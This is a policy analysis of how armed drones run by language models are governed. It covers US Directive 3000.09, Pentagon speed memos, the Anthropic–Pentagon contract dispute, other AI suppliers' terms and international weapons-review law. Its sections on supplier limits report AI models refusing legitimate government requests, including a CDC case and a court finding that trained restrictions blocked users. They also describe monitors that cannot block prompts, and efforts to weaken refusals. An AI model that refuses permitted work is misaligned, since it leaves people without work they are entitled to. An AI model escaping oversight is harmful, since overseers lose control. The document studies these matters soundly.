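The developers' case is already fairly strong for a drone that carries only a camera. If the link fails, the drone can keep looking for the bridge, avoid the weather and come home, and a bad workaround usually means losing one aircraft. Adaptability is also valuable in an armed drone when the link fails, but the commander who was supposed to catch its mistakes can no longer do so. An army could let such a drone keep searching and filming alone, and have the release program reject any target that a person had not picked while the link still worked. Ukraine's last-kilometre weapons already work in much the same way, with no language model on board.

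## How the US military approves AI for weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve some weapons twice, once before formal development and once before they enter service. A drone needs both approvals if it can attack any tank it finds after losing its radio link. If it can attack only a tank that its pilot picked out beforehand, it may enter service through the department's ordinary procedures. The department issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

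The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop" for every attack, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. The revision left this unchanged. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version added a flowchart and a working group to advise officials, but no major new limits.

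### Which systems need senior approval

The directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only a single target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

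An armed drone is therefore autonomous if its orchestrator will carry out "hit any truck in the valley" without asking again, but not if the orchestrator accepts only orders such as "hit the three trucks at the ford". The language model can be the same in either case.

| System | Do the directive's testing rules apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks any tank it finds in an area | Yes | Yes |
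| A drone that attacks only a tank its pilot selected | Yes | No |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Yes | No |
| A drone that carries only a camera | No | No |
| Software for attacking computer networks | No | No |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system | No |

The last row covers tools such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in Iran. The directive applies only to weapons, and the Pentagon could decide that targeting software is not a weapon. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators", as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. If Maven fits that definition, the testing rules would apply to it. Even then, it would not need a senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

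The exemption makes sense only if the operator's decision is a real check. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision and no limit on how many targets one operator may select in a day. An officer who approves a proposed target after 20 seconds has selected it just as much as one who spends an hour. The lack of such limits is a serious gap, given the evidence on automation bias.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although the software that commands drones can increasingly choose targets too. It proposes extending the term to any agent, including command software, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human action. That might cover command software that waits for approval only because of a setting somebody could switch off, since the definition depends on what a system can do.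 The present exemption depends on how people intend a system to work. Software that can only propose targets would still not need senior review under either definition.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Commanders can exercise this judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, and do not have to approve each attack.

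Some flexibility is sensible, because a sailor could not approve every shot at a missile that will hit the ship in seconds. But the rule doesn't specify what officers must be able to notice when a system proposes 1,000 targets a day. Until somebody decides that, engineers cannot test whether ten minutes per target is enough.

### What evidence the directive requires

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt to it. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must finish an attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions. Trained operators must be able to tell from the controls which actions they perform and which the weapon performs.

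These rules touch on all five claims in the orchestrator's safety case, but they do not specify how strong the evidence must be. The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon is robust, without setting a maximum failure rate. It makes one of the under secretaries responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. An official who accepts one wrong task in 1,000 orders and one who accepts only one in a million could both call their result sufficient confidence, though the second needs 1,000 times as many trials without a failure.

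Under one clause of the directive, designers must provide, as "appropriate", technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for an "appropriate understanding of the technology". A strict reading of the clause would keep every current language model out of weapons, but the word "appropriate" means a reviewer could accept a description of the training data and a set of test results, with no explanation of what the model's weights do.

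The directive also sets different requirements for a weapon's AI than for its other parts. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts that are not AI. For the AI, the corresponding task is to write testable requirements for putting the ethical principles into practice. This difference probably reflects how hard it is to specify what a learned system should do, but it means the least understood component may have the vaguest specification.

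The rules on updates are firmer. After the first round of operational testing, engineers must test any change to make sure critical safety features still work. A new language model can change the behaviour of the whole orchestrator, so each replacement should in principle lead to extensive retesting. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data to correct faults.

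### The senior review and its waiver

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. At both stages, the officials must verify seven points, including the testing, the controls and a legal review.

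A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Officials would have to judge whether switching to a newer version of a language model counts as a substantial change. They could not decide this from the developer's release notes alone, because a model that improves only slightly on public benchmarks can still handle one kind of order very differently.

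Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. A 2019 report for Congress, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), found that no weapon was known to have gone through it in the seven years since the first directive. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. The review may deter weak proposals, or developers may design their weapons to fit an exemption.

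The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

### The overdue revision

The 2023 version of the directive appears to still be in force in December 2026. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and to review it every year after that, but no new version seems to have become public. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security.

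The order directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These aims may conflict. The order defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, where test results are the poorest guide to how a language model will behave. The order does call for standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, if Congress pays for one.

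Proposals for the new text differ mostly over definitions. CSIS thinks the revision will matter only if it changes what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth had begun pressing for speed months earlier. The department set out an "AI-first" agenda in three memoranda issued on 9 January 2026 and a speech he gave three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

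In the main memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

The memo orders staff to get the latest models to troops within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Officials must report each month on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. One leading project is to develop agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memo also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which is central to the Pentagon's dispute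 with Anthropic.

Staff must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself a blocker, though the sentence could also be an order to remove obstacles to testing.

The memo creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, and the memo does not exempt it from the board's power. On a plain reading, the board could therefore waive the testing rules that the directive's own waiver leaves in place.

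The 30-day target has no exception for weapons either. A force that gives 200 orders a day would give its orchestrator about 6,000 in that time. Even if the new model handled all of them correctly, that would rule out only failure rates above about one in 2,000.

### The argument from speed

The memo's case for accepting imperfect models depends on the claims that rivals will field such systems, that delay leads to deaths or even lost wars, and that people can fix faults once a system is in use.

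According to CSIS, Russian forces already use "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine and learn from each fight. But CSIS writes in the same paper that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, though a Russian drone has come closest, so the paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. There is also no public evidence that this drone relies on a language model. Competition with Russia is a poor reason to rush a language model through its tests, though it is a good reason to develop drones that can survive jamming.

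A rival that fields a poorly tested system first may not gain an advantage, because its enemies may have more time to find the faults. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, argues that enemies will exploit military AI by poisoning its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

The claim that delay leads to deaths is often true. According to CSIS, a strike with one small piloted drone typically requires three to six Ukrainian or Russian soldiers, and better software could keep some of them away from the front. When an American F-15E was shot down over Iran in April 2026, 155 aircraft and hundreds of people took part in the operation to rescue its crew of two, which would have been unnecessary if the aircraft had been uncrewed.

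Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that hastily revising the directive could lead to accidental attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. Those countries might then close their bases and airspace to US forces. To bring that about, an enemy could try to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

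Which risk is greater depends on the system. Suppose that fielding the orchestrator a month early would save two soldiers, while a month of testing would find and remove any fault that would otherwise kill ten people. If the chance of such a fault is above one in five, testing would save more lives than the delay would lose. The memo ranks the two risks the same way for every system, without estimating either. That ranking is probably right for software that schedules repairs, where a mistake wastes a mechanic's afternoon. But delaying an armed drone that nobody needs this month does little harm. When the need is urgent, the deputy secretary can already waive the senior review.

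Under the memo, the military is to fix faults by giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Chatbot companies likewise release their products first and correct faults later. This approach suits an orchestrator that keeps sending camera drones to the wrong bridge, because commanders would soon complain, but it is unsuitable for strikes because nobody can undo them.

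CSIS makes a better version of this argument. It wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own exercises, rather than wait for a war to learn. The directive allows this, because its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and developers need the first senior approval only after early work to reduce technical risk. An army could therefore learn quickly from an imperfect orchestrator by testing it with a drone that carries a dummy munition.

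### Fewer testers and a new command

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, on the grounds that much of its work was redundant. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funds by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The directive on autonomous weapons makes this office responsible for setting standards for realistic tests and for deciding what retesting the weapons need after changes. Some of the office's work may well have been redundant, but a new model every few months would give it more to do.

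For the same year, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS. Gallego asked whether the group had anyone assigned to prevent and investigate civilian harm. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, which could have supplied such people, had already lost most of its staff.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027 and plans to seek the necessary legislation. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

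*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a planning memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations", so the same organisation would buy drones and use them. This could shorten the time between a soldier's complaint and a repair. It would also put the people who decide whether a drone is ready under the commander who is waiting for it, which makes an independent testing office more important. The command's approved mission covers speed, scale and cost, but not testing. The current directive assigns testing to the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, so the overdue revision would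 be a natural place to specify who tests what the new command buys.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. Under the act for fiscal 2026, a secretary who waives any part of the directive must also tell the defence committees within 30 days why, for which system and for how long, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI policy. The details may go in a classified annex. These reports are unlikely to reveal much about decision-support software, which needs neither an approval nor a waiver.

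The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft would write the senior review into law. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the review, because it cannot waive requirements set by statute. The draft would also require the Pentagon to build in ways for operators to supervise and stop these systems, and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its own directive, and would leave more of the detail to the department. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

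The Senate draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The data are easy to store, but a language model's "logic" could only be the reasoning it writes out, which may not match the calculation that produced the choice. Another provision would create a central collection of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. This may be more useful, because engineers could count errors in deployed systems without having to explain them, much as regulators do with driverless taxis.

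Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal requirement that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Defensive systems that must react at once would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule. The group argues that this would make semi-autonomous operation the default and full autonomy an exception that somebody has to justify.

In five seconds, an officer can stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a friendly vehicle in plain view, but can't look up a building in a second database. One officer could approve 1,000 targets in about 83 minutes without breaking the rule. The group warns that short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping, but its five-second minimum would not prevent that.

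Its other proposal would apply earlier, before a company wins a contract. The company would have to show that its system met standards for robustness, oversight and explainability, and list the system's known failure modes and suitable uses. How hard this would be depends on how the standard defined "explainability". No current language model could pass if the standard required a full account of the model's internal steps. If it instead required evidence about when users should distrust the output, a company could provide that through good tests, and commanders would get the information they most need.

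### The British alternative

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, JSP 936, covers military AI in general, including targeting software that is not itself a weapon. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the policy's standard is "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise than the American phrase. The bigger difference from the American policy is that the British one ties military AI to safety cases.

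An American project has to follow MIL-STD-882E and, if its weapon needs senior review, show officials that it meets a list of requirements. The directive does not require a safety case, but British safety rules do.

For the five-drone orchestrator, the commander's approval of each target is enough to avoid the American senior review. In a British safety case, the engineers would have to show that this approval works, with evidence that tired commanders notice when the model shows them the wrong building. For an opaque model, it is better to ask whether the approval works than only whether it is required. But JSP 936 is also a policy, so ministers can change it. Outsiders seldom see military safety cases, so it is hard to know how often anyone in Britain has had to provide such evidence.

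## Limits set by AI companies in their contracts

A company that supplies a language model to an army can add its own limits to the army's rules. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on two such limits and lost its business with the Pentagon.

### How a supplier can limit military use

The company that makes the model in the drone orchestrator may not want it to choose whom to attack. The company can prohibit this in the contract, usually through a usage policy, which lists things that customers agree not to do. If the army lets the model select targets anyway, the company can cancel the contract or sue. But it has to find out first, and on a classified network few people besides the users know how the army uses the model.

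The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the limits Anthropic set on the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies. The Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores, so only the Pentagon would have held evidence of a breach.

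A company can also train the model to refuse prohibited requests. Because this training is stored in the model's weights, it works even on a computer network the company cannot monitor. But the model can judge a request only from the text it receives. "Hit the truck at the ford" is the same instruction whether the software then waits for a commander's approval or attacks at once, so trained refusals cannot reliably enforce a ban on autonomous weapons.

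Models also refuse legitimate requests. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests break the policy, and the model refuses nine of those ten along with 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It then refuses about 109 requests, about 100 of them legitimate. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A customer can press a supplier to train refusals away, and a customer with access to the weights may be able to do so itself.

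Some suppliers place their own engineers inside the military. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 provides for this, including at combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An engineer working near the orchestrator's operators might notice that someone had switched off the approval step. But the engineers' job under the contract is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their employer what they see.

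A company's firmest limit is control over where the model runs. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. Anthropic gave up that control when it delivered Claude to the Pentagon and its contractors. Lin found that the company could not then access, alter or shut down the model. Its remaining leverage was that it could decline to supply the next version.

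### The dispute over two exclusions

At first, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a danger. Its security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth's January memo then required language similar to "all lawful uses" in all the department's AI contracts.

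On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable but other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might be critical to national defence, and did not reject them in principle. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

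Amodei feared that Claude would fail when used in weapons, but he objected to domestic surveillance because he feared Claude would succeed at it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that his order had no legal basis. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

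Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the laws must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Blocked while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Left in force while the case continued |
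| 27 August | District court, California | Defence procurement law | Unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In March Lin called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. In April the appeals judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After the two rulings, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported.

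Government lawyers told the California court that the designation under the procurement law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley. Code written by Claude could therefore have entered a network from which the designation barred Claude itself.

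The final rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The procurement law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 act covers "any person" who may "manipulate" how a product works. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had good grounds for concern. Restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

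Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Lin's account of what appears to be the same episode makes the evidence about the military operation look thin. In a comment to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use, but the government identified no attempt by the company to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

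Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. By 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, and Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Neither users' preferences nor speed shows how often the new models leave something important out of a summary. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

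On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Lin's August ruling was still in effect in late September, though Axios had expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

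### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that in a democracy, voters can remove a president and courts can stop an unlawful order, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Khlaaf, who shares part of this worry, said in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that companies should not have the power to settle questions of warfare that states have a duty to settle.

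There is also a practical argument against these limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. An officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for a company to respond. A force that used models from five suppliers might also have to keep track of five sets of restrictions.

A contract that allows all lawful uses also allows uses for which nobody has shown that the model works, because the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are policy, not law.

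Anthropic's best argument is that a maker may refuse to supply a product for a job it knows the product cannot do. A company that knows its rope holds 200 kilograms can decline to sell it for lifting 400, even if the lift is legal. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. A supplier's warning that its product is unfit is usually more credible than a sales pitch, because the supplier loses money by giving it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures in response to its refusal could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

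The warning would be more useful with numbers. Amodei's statement gave no failure rate and no threshold for a model to meet, so the Pentagon could not tell what improvement would satisfy Anthropic. It also described the models of February 2026, which Anthropic has since replaced. The reliability argument does not support the ban on surveillance, which rests on a judgement about what a democracy should allow. Anthropic may still decline surveillance work, but its knowledge of Claude gives it no special authority on that question.

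These two positions conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The courts have had to decide whether the government may punish a company for refusing, which is a narrower question than who should set the limits on military AI.

In the memo that justified the designation under the procurement law, Michael also warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The technical worry is sound, but the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity is a reason to keep Claude off classified networks, it applies equally to Claude's replacements.

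### What the exclusions leave out

Critics object that Anthropic's exclusions are too easy to comply with. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". As long as a person approves each target, however quickly, the ban allows Claude to summarise the intelligence and help plan the attack, even for a strike like the one at Minab.

The prototype contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025 all mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close involvement casts doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. The contract language does not prove her point, because "autonomous systems" could include a drone that carries only a camera, and Anthropic openly supports partly autonomous weapons.

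A contract could go further and regulate how people check targets, for example by capping the number one officer may approve in a day or requiring a second source of information for each building. Such terms would address the errors that automation bias makes likely. But a supplier that cannot see whether a person approves targets at all cannot count the approvals, and the Pentagon would have more reason to complain that a company was running its operations.

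### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day that Trump banned Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The company says its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. This stated list of restrictions is longer than Anthropic's. OpenAI also argued that its deal was safer than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Amodei, whose company had just lost the work to OpenAI, called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked.

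The published records cannot settle this. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit, but the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. The Intercept concludes that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on the wording. For example, a clause might forbid autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires a person to decide. Such a clause would forbid very little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack.

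The records also include a version of OpenAI's contract that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after reporters contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Outsiders cannot check this because the corresponding section of the February contract is blacked out. Even if the phrase appeared only in a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted to weaken model refusals, the one limit that works on a network the supplier cannot see.

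Even less is public about Google's and xAI's contracts. As of September, the government had not released their contracts for classified networks, and the documents it had released contained no oversight section. Neither company answered The Intercept's questions about them. In 2025, Google had dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The agreements were for "lawful operational use" (The Washington Times, 2026). With so many suppliers, if only one company insists on a restriction, the main effect is that the Pentagon uses another company's model. A limit would change what the Pentagon does only if all the main suppliers insisted on it or Congress made it law.

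### What a contract adds to a safety case

A safety case can include a limit on use that is stated in a contract. If the orchestrator's contract forbids attacks on targets that no person has selected, the engineers can add that limit to the operating conditions and enforce it with ordinary code. A reviewer can then check the code without trusting the supplier or the army.

A contract can limit how a model is used, but it doesn't show how often the model misreads an order within those limits, or whether a tired commander notices. A supplier's permission is not evidence that its model is fit for a use, whether the supplier agrees to "all lawful uses" or, like Anthropic, refuses one and permits the rest. Anthropic's refusal is some evidence that Claude was unfit for the use it refused.

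A contract can, however, require a supplier to provide evidence, including a list of known failure modes, notice before any change of model, and access to the weights for internal checks. The 2025 contracts already call for the four companies to forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf calls this a conflict of interest, says the companies' forecasts so far have included little evidence, and wants independent assessors instead. The forecasts could still help those assessors decide what to test first. For instance, if OpenAI warned that its model confuses similar place names, testers could give the orchestrator several thousand orders containing such names.

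## International law and the talks on autonomous weapons

The law of war applies to the army that uses the model, whatever the supplier's contract allows. The law's rules on attack place duties on people and states, and a commander cannot transfer those duties to software.

### What an attacker must do

Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who is unsure whether a civilian building such as a school is in military use to presume that it is not. A model that outputs only the label "barracks" does not show how uncertain that label is, so the attacker may not know that the rule applies.

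Attackers must also take feasible precautions by verifying the target, choosing weapons and times that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can call off a drone that has lost its radio link, so its commander has to take precautions before launch, perhaps by letting it search for only 20 minutes along a road that cameras have just shown to be empty. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a platoon under fire can check less than a staff planning next week's strikes. But an army that chooses to attack 1,000 targets in a day, as the United States did in Iran, can only weakly argue that it had no time to check them.

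Even an attack on a proper military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula exists for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A model might estimate that four people live beside a parked truck, but the commander still has to decide whether destroying that truck today justifies the risk to them.

The law judges attackers by what they knew or could reasonably have found out, so an honest mistake is not always a breach. A model's failure rates therefore matter in court as well as in a safety case. Suppose the drone orchestrator shows a commander the wrong building and the commander approves the strike. The deaths may be a lawful accident if testers had shown that the model almost never confused such buildings and the commander looked at the picture. The commander's reliance on the model is much harder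 to defend if nobody had tested it on similar buildings.

### Reviewing an opaque weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol sets out no procedure for this weapons review, and states need not publish the results.

Article 36 binds Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine, but not the United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan or Turkey, which have not joined the protocol. The basic duties of an attacker still apply to those six states as customary law. The United States has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous ones. Ukraine's delegate noted in a September debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*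 (2026), that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews and some parties have no review procedure.

Reviewers of a new bomb need to know where it lands and how far the blast reaches. Suppose half the bombs land within 10 metres of the aiming point. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share landing more than r metres away is 2^(−(r/10)²). About one bomb in 500 lands more than 30 metres away, and about one in 30 million lands more than 50 metres away. Real bombs can fail in ways the formula leaves out, such as a jammed fin, but reviewers can still draw a circle on a map and check who lives inside it.

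Reviewers cannot draw a circle on a map that will contain a language model's mistakes. An orchestrator that misreads "ford" as "fort" could send the drone two kilometres away, to a place nobody had examined. The reviewers would need to know how often and in what conditions the system goes wrong, what it attacks when it does, and which parts of the surrounding software would stop it. An army that had written a good safety case would already have most of this evidence.

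A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can aim it at a particular military objective, but the law sets no numerical threshold for this. An orchestrator that misdirects one order in 1,000 would probably pass, since many ordinary weapons miss more often. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal, expected use, so they can attach conditions to its approval. They might approve the orchestrator for attacks on vehicles in open country, inside a boundary that ordinary code enforces, and reject it for towns.

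Updates are harder to review. At the September talks, Britain and Mozambique wanted a new review whenever a modification had a "material" effect on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, and the chair adopted the word. Reviewers can often judge the effect of a new gun barrel from the drawings, but they would learn almost nothing from comparing a language model's old and new weights, so they would have to run the tests to find out whether they needed a review. One workable method would be to put several thousand recorded orders through both versions and review the new one in full if it picked different targets more than a few times.

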